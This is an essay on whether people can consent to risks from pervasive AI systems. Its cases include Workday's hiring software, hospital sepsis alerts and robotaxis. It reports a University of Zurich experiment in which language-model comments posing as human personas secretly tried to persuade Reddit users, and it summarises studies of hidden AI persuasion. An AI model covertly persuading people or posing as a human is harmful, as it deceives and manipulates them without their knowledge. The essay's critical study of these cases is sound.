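# Acceptable risk from pervasive AI systems when people cannot consent

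## What does it take to consent to a risk?

A risk is the possibility of harm. People expose one another to risks all the time by driving, prescribing drugs and building power stations, and lately by running artificial intelligence (AI) systems that screen, advise, watch or drive. They commonly defend this by saying that the person at risk agreed to it. That defence is often unavailable for a pervasive AI system, one so widely used, or with such far-reaching effects, that people cannot realistically avoid being affected by it. Whether anything else could justify the risk depends partly on what consent does when people give it.

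A surgeon proposes an operation and explains to the patient what it involves, how often it goes wrong and what will probably happen without it. The patient thinks it over and signs a consent form. In another case, a woman applies for a job, and a program ranks her application below the cut-off. No human reads it, and she is refused without ever learning that the program exists. The patient may die during the operation, while the applicant has lost, at worst, a job she should have had. Yet the surgeon can answer a complaint by saying that the patient agreed to the risk, and the employer cannot say the same of the applicant.

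### What consent changes

Surgery carries the same dangers, such as infection, whether or not the patient agrees to it. But agreement changes the moral standing of the act, since cutting open a person who has not agreed is a grave assault. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Hurd (1996) compared this to magic, in that a person can nod and make a barrier to other people's actions disappear. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes Hurd's line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake".

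However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents only to someone else's doing a particular thing to her, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to one operation has not consented to an experimental procedure that the surgeon tries while she is under anaesthesia. The applicant who sent in the form agreed that the employer might consider her application, but it is at least open to dispute whether scoring by an undisclosed program falls under that description.

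A person must also express consent through some behaviour, such as signing a form or holding out an arm when a nurse comes with a needle. Critics of "presumed consent" accept that silence can express agreement where a convention gives it that meaning, but they object to treating it as agreement anywhere else.

### The conditions of valid consent

Most of the thinking about when consent is valid comes from medicine, where the requirement is fairly recent. Ancient Greek Hippocratic writings advised physicians to conceal most things from the patient. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made the voluntary consent of research subjects essential, and over the twentieth century informed consent replaced the older trust in doctors' judgement. Bioethicists define valid consent as agreement by a competent person who understands the proposal and is free to refuse.

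Competence is the capacity to make the decision in question. When a patient lacks it, authority passes to instructions he left earlier or to someone who speaks for him.

Whoever proposes a risk has a duty of disclosure. In a clinical trial, this covers the purpose, methods, risks, benefits, and alternatives to taking part. Nobody can disclose everything, so courts have used three standards for what to include: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given their own values, however unusual. Lying breaches the duty, and so does telling the truth in Latin to a patient who isn't expected to understand it. Honest ignorance does not, and bioethicists generally hold that a person can validly consent to a trial whose side effects are not yet known.

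Understanding is harder to achieve than disclosure, because people can hear a full explanation and take in little of it. Many trial participants do not understand that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce general knowledge rather than to help them recover. Some philosophers hold that a person who does not understand has not really authorised anything. Others, including Gopal Sreenivasan, hold that it is enough for the investigator to explain things properly and give the person a fair opportunity to understand. This dispute matters in practice because an investigator can meet the duty to disclose with a long, complete form that makes understanding less likely.

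Consent also requires the freedom to refuse. Most philosophers take coercion to be a kind of threat, in which the person must agree or end up much worse off than she is now or ought to be. A robber's victim hands over the money under such a threat. Cases without a threat are more difficult. Suppose that a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some writers regard his consent as involuntary, because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with horrible side effects has no decent alternative either, and it would be absurd to withhold the drug from her on that ground. One proposed answer is that consent fails only where the offer itself unfairly removes options, as the robber's does. That seems roughly right about coercion, but how free people are to refuse also depends a good deal on what happens to them if they do. If the investigators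 gave the poor man the drug whether or not he enrolled, his decision to enrol would plainly be freer.

People who give valid consent can usually also withdraw it. The patient can change his mind on the way to the operating theatre, though hardly halfway through the operation. Research participants can leave at any point, and perhaps cannot waive that right. Refusal also requires much less than consent. A patient who has misunderstood the facts cannot give valid consent, but the surgeon must still respect his refusal. The applicant could neither consent nor refuse, because nobody asked her.

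Few cases require all of this in full. Nurses take blood without first explaining the risks of needles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sliding scale, on which the need for robust consent grows with the riskiness of the intervention, its impact on a person's life, the controversy over the values involved, the privacy of the body part, and the conflicts of interest of an unsupervised practitioner. Some of these medical factors also apply when an employer screens job applicants, since a job can alter the course of a life and the employer has its own reasons for wanting cheap screening.

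### Risk, and what makes it acceptable

The word "risk" has several meanings, which Hansson (2004) distinguishes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* using the example of smoking. It can mean an unwanted event, as when lung cancer is called a risk that smokers run, or the cause of one, as when smoking is called a health risk. It can also mean a probability, as in the statement that the risk of smoking shortening a smoker's life is as high as 50%. Professional analysts mostly use it to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. Here, a risk means the possibility of a harm, described where possible by its probability and severity. The European Union's AI Act combines the same two quantities in its definition, as Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) note.

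Keeping the two quantities apart matters because multiplying them hides things that people reasonably care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) has two examples. Compare a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is

1/1,000 × 1 = 0.001 for the single death, and

1/100,000 × 50 = 0.0005 for the disaster.

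Anyone who minimises only expected deaths must therefore choose the gamble with fifty lives. Many people would rather avoid the disaster, and it is hard to show that they are mistaken. Someone minimising expected deaths must also prefer exposing one person to a 90% chance of death over exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance, because the expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

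In the case of the hundred, the product leaves out individual risk, which is one person's probability of harm in a given period. In the case of the fifty, it leaves out collective risk, which describes how many people may suffer harm, especially at once. The two raise different problems for consent. A person can weigh a 1% chance of death and perhaps accept it for a good enough reason, but no one person is entitled to accept the chance that fifty people die at once.

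A risk imposition is an act that exposes someone else to a possible harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Someone who drops a brick from a tall building without looking has imposed a risk on the people in the street, even if the brick hits no one.

A risk can also harm people without anyone being able to identify the victims or even detect the harm. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the thousand people exposed to it. The first causes a liver cancer that almost never occurs otherwise, so doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Fifteen people fall ill, but about ten of them would have done so anyway, and nobody can tell which ten. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, an increase too small to distinguish from random variation. Hansson's rule of thumb is that epidemiological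 studies reliably detect only increases of about a tenth or more over the usual rate. If a hiring program wrongly rejected a few more good candidates than a human recruiter would, the harm would resemble that of the second or third chemical. The applicant could be one of those extra candidates, but nobody could tell, and at best a statistician could say how many there were.

The remaining distinction is between accepted risks, which people in fact put up with, and acceptable risks, which it is justified to impose. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) warns against inferring that a risk is acceptable because people accept it, and retells a case from Louisiana. A company that planned a uranium enrichment plant asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". They did so, which was acceptance of a sort, but the company had not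 told them that the plant carried radiological risks or given them a quantitative estimate of the danger. It had also consulted communities some distance away and passed over those closest to the proposed sites, who would have borne the most risk.

Even with better information, people's acceptance of a risk would not always show that it is acceptable. Taebi points out that a poor country may agree to store a rich country's nuclear waste because it needs the money, and that people not yet born, who will live with the waste, cannot agree to it. A lack of acceptance does not show that a risk is unacceptable either. If everyone whom a new railway might endanger could veto it, as a patient can veto an operation, there would be no railways. Taebi still considers the views of exposed people relevant. They know local facts that planners miss, and their objections are often the earliest sign that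 something is unfair. Whether people accept a risk is therefore evidence, sometimes strong evidence, about whether it is acceptable, but both acceptance and rejection can mislead.

### Who decides, who benefits, who bears the risk

Much of the difference between the patient and the applicant comes from their roles in the risk. Almost any risk involves someone who decides about it, someone who benefits from it, and someone who is exposed to it. One person can hold more than one of these roles. An ethical analysis of a risk can start by identifying who holds each role and whether any combination is troubling, as *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) does.

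Consent is easiest to obtain when one person holds all three roles. A climber who picks her own route makes the decision, enjoys the climb and bears the risk of falling. The patient comes close to this, since the surgeon proposes the operation but the patient makes the final decision and could benefit or suffer from it. In the applicant's case, the roles are split between two parties. The employer chose the program and saves money by using it, while the applicant bears the risk of a wrongful rejection. Douglas and colleagues, who apply a classification by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff to AI, treat this pattern as a negative externality. It is a problem partly because a party that gains without bearing the risk has less reason to be careful.

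Their classification also covers other patterns. A regulator may decide how to distribute benefits and dangers among other people without sharing in either. A company may take on a risk for its customers' benefit. Microsoft, for example, has promised to pay the legal costs of users of its programming assistant GitHub Copilot if what they make with it infringes copyright.

People put at risk by the same robotaxi, a self-driving car that carries paying passengers, can differ in how far they have consented to that risk. A passenger consents to run the risk by getting in, but she does not choose how large it is, because the developer decides how the car brakes and recognises cyclists. A pedestrian at a crossing has not chosen to run the risk at all. Douglas and colleagues observe that other road users have no way to keep the cars off their streets short of campaigning for a ban.

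Douglas and colleagues sort the people around an AI system into a longer list of classes, including end-users, "data-subjects", whose personal data was used to train it, and "prediction-recipients", who do not use the system but are affected by its outputs. Pedestrians and surgical patients are both prediction-recipients. For questions of consent, it helps to divide people instead by whether anyone could ask for their agreement and whether they have a practical way to refuse. This gives four groups, the last of which matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

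| Group | Example | What they could agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A robotaxi passenger | Using the system or not, on the terms the provider sets |
| People about whom a system decides | A job applicant whom a program scores | Assessment by software, if someone tells them of it and offers another route |
| Bystanders | A pedestrian on the robotaxi's route | Very little one by one; at most, rules that a community adopts for its streets |
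| Everyone exposed to large-scale failures | The population of a country, or of the world, if a frontier system caused a catastrophe | Nothing individually; at most, a decision that a public body takes for all of them |

The groups describe positions rather than kinds of people. The passenger becomes a bystander when she steps onto the pavement, and everyone belongs to the last group, even people who have never used an AI system. The basis for individual agreement gets weaker further down the table.

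What could replace consent depends on why consent matters, which is unsettled even in medicine. If consent matters because it protects people's welfare, something that protects them better might replace it. Studies of anonymised health records are a plausible case. The main danger there is a data leak, a risk few patients can assess, so good security and democratic decisions about the remaining risk may serve them better than a consent form. But if consent matters because nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, an unaccountable system would still wrong the people it affects, even if it were safe.

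A similar difficulty arises in the ethics of risk generally. Each person plausibly has a right not to be put at risk by others, but the right cannot be absolute, or nobody could drive a car through a town where other people live. Something must therefore override it in some cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk calls the task of determining which ones the "exemption problem". The patient's surgeon does not have to solve it, because the patient waived the right. The employer and the developer whose car passes the pedestrian have no such waiver, so something other than agreement would have to make the risks they impose acceptable.

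## How are people exposed to AI without choosing or knowing it?

People may be exposed to AI because they cannot avoid it, because they do not know about it, or for both reasons. Both applied to the job applicant whom a program ranked below the cut-off. She could not avoid the program without giving up her chance at the job, and she did not know it existed. A pedestrian can see a driverless car but cannot keep it off her street, and a data centre's neighbours may know about the pollution from its generators but be unable to avoid it. A man who spends an evening arguing online with a program he believes is a person could leave without losing anything, and stays only because he does not know.

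A risk is involuntary if the exposed person did not choose it and cannot reasonably avoid it. An exposure is unknown if the person is unaware of it, or if nobody has yet identified the harms it might cause. Exposure can be unavoidable but known, like the pedestrian's; avoidable but unknown, like that of the man online; or both unavoidable and unknown, like the applicant's. "Avoidable" here means that the person could avoid the exposure if she knew about it. Telling the man that he is arguing with a program would be enough to let him stop. Notice would not help the pedestrian, who already knows about the exposure but cannot avoid it, and the applicant would need both notice and another way to apply.

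### Job applicants

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit before a federal court in San Francisco, concerns the screening of job applicants on a very large scale. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. More than 11,500 organisations use it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the company's latest court filings. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), by the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340, reports figures from the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness: in 2024 people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software, and employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every thirteen applications, so an applicant can learn almost nothing from a rejection about who or what rejected her.

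The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Candidate Skills Match, one of the disputed features. It extracts the skills listed in a job posting and in the applicant's form or CV, then reports to the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless the score is pending or the program cannot produce one. Spotlight does something similar, and Fetch brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. Each employer decides whether to switch these features on.

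An applicant who knows that an employer uses Workday still does not know whether software will score her. She cannot tell from the result either. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups, and argues from this that they cannot trace their rejections to its features.

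This ignorance has become an issue in the lawsuit. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part, which is open only to applicants aged forty or over whom the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Workday argues that there is no evidence this happened to the overwhelming majority of them. The applicants may well be unable to produce any, because they don't hold the records. The court noted in 2025 that Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with the customer's agreement, can look up an applicant's match score.

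A job applicant who wanted to be certain that Workday's software never scored her would have to pass over every employer on the platform, including those that had never switched on the scoring features. Workday's customers reportedly include two-thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, so many people looking for work cannot avoid exposure. Even someone who has read about the lawsuit would not know whether the software had scored a particular application.

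The plaintiffs have so far alleged much more harm than they have shown. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that they rejected him every time, sometimes within hours. The court has let the suit proceed on a theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but fall harder on a protected group, and has rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Workday denies wrongdoing, saying that its tools assess qualifications and that employers decide whom to reject. According to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained do not record age, and their expert neither analysed age nor offered an opinion on causation. A statistician could try to count the extra cancers from Hansson's chemicals, but here she would first have to estimate people's ages, perhaps from their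 graduation dates, which the court has suggested as a substitute.

American law does not always require that count. In the 2025 order, the court held that an applicant who only wants to stop the practice need not show that she was qualified or would have got the job. She must show that the software denied her an equal footing with other candidates and that she intends to apply through the platform again. The injury is the unfair screening itself, so every older applicant screened by a biased program would have suffered it, including those whom a fair process would have rejected. An applicant seeking damages for a lost job may have to show more.

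The case is still some way from trial. A federal judge has also let claims under California law proceed, Law360 reported in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop the applicants from suing as a class, which it said would include millions of people, and to break up the group suing over age. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

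### Hospital patients

Some patients are in a similar position to the applicant, except that the software is meant to help them. Hospitals have built AI warnings into their electronic medical records to identify patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) observe in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that neither the patient nor the clinician can typically opt out of these warnings. They contrast the warnings with a chatbot that screens people for depression before a therapy appointment. Patients who know about the chatbot can decline to use it.

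A patient who objected to the AI sepsis warnings could in principle go to another hospital, but someone ill enough to develop sepsis would struggle to find one. Whether she knows about the warnings depends on what the hospital tells her. If it adds a line about AI to the admission papers, she has been informed, at least on paper, but is no more able to avoid the exposure. Spector-Bagdady and London call this kind of agreement "front-door consent", in which the patient accepts the terms, usually without reading them, or gets no care at that clinic.

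Whether and how much the warnings harm a patient depends on their accuracy. A missed case might falsely reassure the staff, and a false alarm might lead to unnecessary treatment. An accurate system could save her life, and if she could opt out, she would run the same risk of sepsis with nobody watching for it. Spector-Bagdady and London object to hospitals adopting tools on weak evidence and insist that telling patients about a tool does not lower the standard of accuracy it must meet. A patient can therefore benefit from a tool she could not avoid and did not know about, but without good evidence about the tool, neither she nor her doctor can tell whether she does.

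### Members of a debate forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran dozens of accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The team wanted to test whether AI could change people's minds. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, wrote the comments, and the researchers reviewed them before posting (Willison 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Some were written as if by a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

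The members did not know they were debating with a program. Willison describes the forum as well moderated, yet even its moderators found out only when the researchers emailed them, and they told the members in late April 2025. Members who objected could have closed the page and missed only a debate, so the exposure was avoidable, but they did not know about it. In a sense they had refused in advance, since the forum had a rule against AI-generated comments. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* quotes the researchers' apology for breaking that rule, in which they also maintained that the topic was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

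These members had reason to complain even though they had asked strangers to change their minds, because they had invited argument from other people who believed what they said about themselves. Someone who softened her view of sexual violence because a supposed survivor disagreed with her would have been swayed by invented experiences.

The Zurich team's claim that its study was necessary is also open to doubt. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). A downloaded copy cannot show whether a live exchange changes the mind of someone who suspects nothing, but researchers can study that by recruiting people for a study and keeping only the persuasion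 secret from them.

A university spokeswoman told Ho (2025), a Washington Post reporter, that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the four-study project, including the Reddit experiment, the year before. By the end of April 2025, the moderators had complained to the university and Reddit was making formal legal demands of the researchers. The deception is beyond dispute, but any particular member would find it much harder to show that it harmed her, because she would have to work out which of the strangers she had argued with were bots and what her opinion would have been without them.

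The experiment had a well-known precedent in January 2012, when Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether emotions spread from person to person online. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes how a program counted emotional words in friends' posts and hid a small, random share of the cheerful or the gloomy ones. The experimenters then checked the mood of the users' own posts and found quite a small effect.

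The users did not know about this. Part of the researchers' defence was that a program always filters the feed anyway. Facebook had stated that it picks about 300 items out of an average of 1,500 for each user. But Puschmann and Bozdag cite research in which most users did not know exactly how the filtering worked, or that it happened at all. If so, the researchers were defending one hidden exposure by pointing to a larger one. People could also avoid this exposure by leaving Facebook, but that is harder than leaving a debate forum because they may lose touch with friends.

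### What hidden persuasion achieves

In the best test so far, hidden AI persuasion had surprisingly little effect compared with open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without disclosing that it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

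So hidden exposure is not always very harmful. But secrecy may not be why the hidden persuasion was weak, because the two groups also differed in how much persuasion they received. The open persuader argued only about economic policy, while the hidden one could argue about it only when someone raised the subject, which people may seldom do when they want help with an email.

Other experiments suggest that the amount of argument matters more than the secrecy. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs, researchers warned some participants that the AI would try to persuade them, but belief in that group still fell by 9.1 points. The estimated difference from the unwarned group was 1.8 points, and the margin of uncertainty easily includes zero. The effect fell sharply only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence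 or reasoned counterargument.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters across nearly 19,000 conversations, mainly because the AI could present more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

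If that is right, the 1 percentage point figure applies to a hidden persuader that gets few chances to persuade. The Zurich bots had a chance in every discussion on r/changemyview, because each one began with someone asking for counterarguments. A result from a general-purpose chatbot is weak evidence of how far such people might move.

Even a small average effect could matter across many users. If a chatbot with 100 million users pushed them all towards the same side of a yes-or-no question and shifted the share choosing that side by 1 percentage point, about a million people would change their answer, and none of them could tell that the chatbot was the reason. This calculation assumes that the experimental result would carry over to other topics and to ordinary use, which it may not.

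Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that persuasive power on the scale that studies report should be visible in the world by now, and that there is no evidence of it. This argument is fair for open persuasion but weaker for hidden persuasion, which is designed to leave no evidence. The moderators of one carefully run forum, for example, learned that more than a thousand comments were AI-written only when the people who had posted them told them.

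### Whether people notice

People can be unaware that they are exposed to AI even when the exposure is disclosed. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an online experiment in Germany in which participants read a short text about nutrition, which for some of them was labelled as written by AI. Only about 42% of those who read a labelled text reported afterwards that it had mentioned a source. The labels made no meaningful difference to how people rated the text, possibly because most readers had overlooked them. People scrolling through a phone seem unlikely to do better than study participants who had a short text and little else to look at. Still, someone who doesn't remember a label hasn't necessarily mistaken a program for a person, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often people fail to notice AI.

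People who know they are talking to an AI are not always more guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more. The Zurich bots may therefore have been less persuasive because they posed as people. That would not excuse the deception, since members who knew could at least have left. The topics in the experiments were also trivial, and people might well defend their political views harder.

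Surveys cannot easily measure how often people encounter AI without knowing it. They can ask people whether they have used a chatbot or think software has screened their job application, but people cannot report encounters they never noticed, and they may report ones that never happened. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people material whose origin the researchers already know, as in the German experiment, but this measures attention in a study rather than exposure in daily life. A direct count would have to come from the operators' own records, such as Workday's match scores, which applicants cannot look up.

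## Can people consent to risks they cannot avoid or do not know about?

Neither the applicant turned down by the employer's program nor the pedestrians robotaxis pass have consented, but only the robotaxi company can say that asking was impossible. The employer had the applicant's contact details and could have told her about the program and asked whether she minded. The robotaxi company has no way of knowing which pedestrians its cars will pass next month, so it cannot ask them beforehand.

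MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, described consent as the most promising way to justify centralized decisions that put people at risk, but conceded that nobody can obtain actual consent from very large numbers of people. There are several obstacles to obtaining it. Some affect robotaxis but not hiring software, and an operator could remove some of them.

### Why consent fails

Anyone seeking consent must first know whom to ask. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that this may be very hard even when a technology enters only one part of society. A robotaxi company, for example, would have to identify every resident of the city and every future visitor. AI can also harm people through someone else's use of it. If a man loses the family's savings by following a chatbot's bad advice, his wife is harmed even if she has never used a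 chatbot, and the developer does not know she exists. Employers and hospitals cannot claim this difficulty, because they keep records on the people concerned.

Informed consent also requires that the relevant information exist. Van de Poel argues that, with a new technology, the information a rational person would need may not exist, because some of the possible harms are unknown. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, adds that estimates of technological risk depend on more varied assumptions than estimates of medical risk. Researchers test a drug under controlled conditions, and doctors then prescribe it for a narrow purpose, whereas people use most other products in ways and places that risk assessors could only guess at. The uses of a general-purpose chatbot are even harder to predict, since it may help one person draft a will and advise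 another about chest pain.

People can consent to uncertain risks, as they do in clinical trials. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, discuss engineered nanomaterials, whose health effects are poorly understood. They note that even drugs already on the market often turn out to have unexpected side effects. In their view, consent requires an open discussion of how much is unknown. That seems right, but a trial participant knows that she is in a trial, that the staff are watching for side effects and that she can leave. Someone who does not know she is exposed to a risk has not agreed to accept that uncertainty.

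Timing makes this worse. Van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a writer on technology policy, formulated in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, society may depend on it too heavily to change it easily. So people often find it easiest to refuse a technology when they know least about it. Job seekers could perhaps have avoided online application platforms when few employers used them, but nobody could have told them then how software would later score their applications.

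Some people know enough about a risk but still cannot refuse it, and Spruit and colleagues write that reflection cannot compensate for a lack of alternatives. A witness told Canada's parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that for pollutants in the surrounding environment "we have no choice at all about the exposure pathway". The pedestrian is in a similar position, while the applicant and the sepsis patient could refuse only by accepting ruinous consequences.

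The remaining obstacle to consent is that one person's choice can expose others to risk. Van de Poel contrasts nanoparticles in sunscreen, whose risks fall largely on the person who chooses to wear it, with a nuclear meltdown, which would endanger everyone nearby. Many AI products seem like sunscreen because one customer buys them and accepts the terms, but they also affect other people. Stein's *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of smart speakers, which can record guests who have accepted no terms and may not have noticed the device.

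### What happens if everyone has a veto

Even if an operator found everyone affected, told them what it knew and promised that nobody would suffer for refusing, it would still have to decide what to do when somebody refused.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that informed consent in medicine gives a single non-expert, the patient, a veto over some interventions even against the will of many other people. This is tolerable largely because the operation is on her body, and the surgeon can still operate on everyone else. A robotaxi company cannot take its cars off the street for only one pedestrian, so giving her a veto would let her stop the service for the whole city. Van de Poel, following Hansson, questions whether anyone should have that power, however large the benefits to everyone else.

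The veto would also be almost certain to stop any large project. Suppose that each person has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, which is far more support than most proposals get, and that people decide independently. The chance that all of them agree is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%, for 1,000 people, and

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005, or 0.005%, for 10,000 people.

A town of 10,000 would have an even chance of unanimous agreement if each resident were about 99.993% likely to agree. If each were 99% likely to agree, a village of 1,000 would have almost no chance of unanimous agreement.

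Neighbours talk to one another and read the same news, so their decisions are not independent, and this can make unanimity more likely than calculated. But a veto also gives people a reason to refuse even if they have no objection to the cars. They could hold out for a payment, because the company needs every signature.

The veto would also apply to everyday activities. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) observes that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom of action, citing an essay by Samuel Scheffler in the collection *To Breathe Freely* (1985). Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, makes a similar point about very strong rights against trivial risks, such as the risk to people on the ground from planes flying overhead. In another essay in the 1985 collection, Judith Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally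 causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. Few people would say that she needed her neighbour's permission to turn it on.

These arguments show that imposing a risk cannot always require the consent of everyone exposed to it. They do not show that objections count for nothing, or that a company may do as it likes once it has established that it cannot ask everyone. In *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, for example, Lercher defends a moral right against pollution that other considerations can override. The arguments are also much weaker for small groups. If one household wants to spray pesticide beside another's garden, the two can negotiate directly, and giving the second household a veto would not bring ordinary life to a halt.

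A veto is also a poor tool for many of the people who would hold it, because it comes too late and lets them say only yes or no. Asveld notes that a patient who reaches the consent form has already accepted the aims of medicine, whereas people often dispute the aims of a technology. Opponents of antennas for 3G mobile phones complained in a pamphlet that the existing network was good enough and that the new antennas served only luxury. A form asking them to accept a certain level of radiation would not have addressed that complaint. Someone who objects to hiring software may likewise want the employer to read applications differently, and withdrawing her own application would not achieve that.

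### Tacit consent

If nobody can get signed consent from a whole city, perhaps people's behaviour can count as consent. On this view, someone who keeps using a technology, or keeps living where others use it, has tacitly agreed to its risks. Some risk analysts apply this reasoning to whole societies. *Workplace Pollution* (Shrader-Frechette, 2001) describes the method of "revealed preferences", which treats the levels of risk that people already live with as levels to which society has implicitly consented.

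This is partly true, since people often express agreement without words. If a man reads that chatbots invent facts and keeps asking his chatbot questions, even though he has other ways to look things up, his behaviour is good evidence that he has chosen to accept the risk, because he knew about it and could easily have stopped.

American courts have considered how far this reasoning applies to telephones. As Stein recounts, the Supreme Court held in 1979 that a man who dialled a number had assumed the risk that the phone company would reveal it to the police. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court refused to extend this to records of where a mobile phone had been. A phone generates those records without its owner doing anything beyond switching it on, so the owner had not assumed the risk in any meaningful sense. These cases concern police searches, not injuries, but it is useful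 to distinguish, as they do, between risks a person takes by doing something and risks that arise whatever she does.

Most exposure to pervasive AI is more like the location records. The pedestrian keeps walking to work after the robotaxis arrive, but it would be strange to call that agreement, since she would have to move house or stay indoors to express disagreement. The members of the Reddit forum who kept posting while the Zurich bots argued with them were not tacitly agreeing either, because people cannot tacitly agree to something they don't know is happening. Tacit consent therefore fails in the cases that most need a substitute for express consent. At best it shows that people accept a risk, which does not make the risk acceptable.

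### Consent through wages and prices

Markets offer a more definite sign of agreement, since money changes hands. The standard example is dangerous work. According to a theory that goes back to Adam Smith, employers must pay more to fill dangerous jobs, and a worker who takes one has traded some safety for a higher wage. The theory is attractive because the worker decides for herself what the danger is worth, and the employer has a reason to reduce it, since safer jobs can pay less.

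Many regulations reflect this idea. According to Shrader-Frechette, American rules in 2001 let nuclear workers receive up to 5,000 millirems of radiation a year, fifty times the public limit of 100. *Environmental Justice and the Working Class* (2024) reports that regulations have for decades allowed significantly more pollution in workplace air than in outdoor air. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Robert Hughes, a former bioethics fellow at the US National Institutes of Health, said the usual attitude in business was that a dangerous job is fine if there is consent, fair pay and reasonable safety.

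Shrader-Frechette replies that the wage justifies the risk only if workers know the dangers and have other jobs to choose from. Often they don't know the dangers. In the early 1990s, workers at the Mound nuclear facility in Ohio cleaned up dangerous materials while a contractor left their test samples unanalysed for years. When the contractor analysed the samples, 15 of 31 workers tested positive for actinium-227, a radioactive metal, and it withheld the results from the government for another nine months. Coal miners in Appalachia, a poor mountain region of the eastern United States, may well have known that mining was dangerous, but absentee corporations controlled most of the land and the only jobs, so a miner who wanted different work generally had to leave.

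The miner's decision may still count for something, since he presumably preferred the mine to unemployment, and closing it would not have helped him. But his decision shows only that the job was better than his alternatives, not that the owners were entitled to leave the mine as dangerous as it was.

The larger problem with AI is that many of the people at risk are not parties to any bargain, so a price cannot express their consent. A robotaxi company can offer its passengers a lower fare, and they can decide whether the saving is worth the risk, but a cyclist in the next lane gets nothing. Nobody pays an applicant for being assessed by a program that might misjudge her.

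### Assumption of risk

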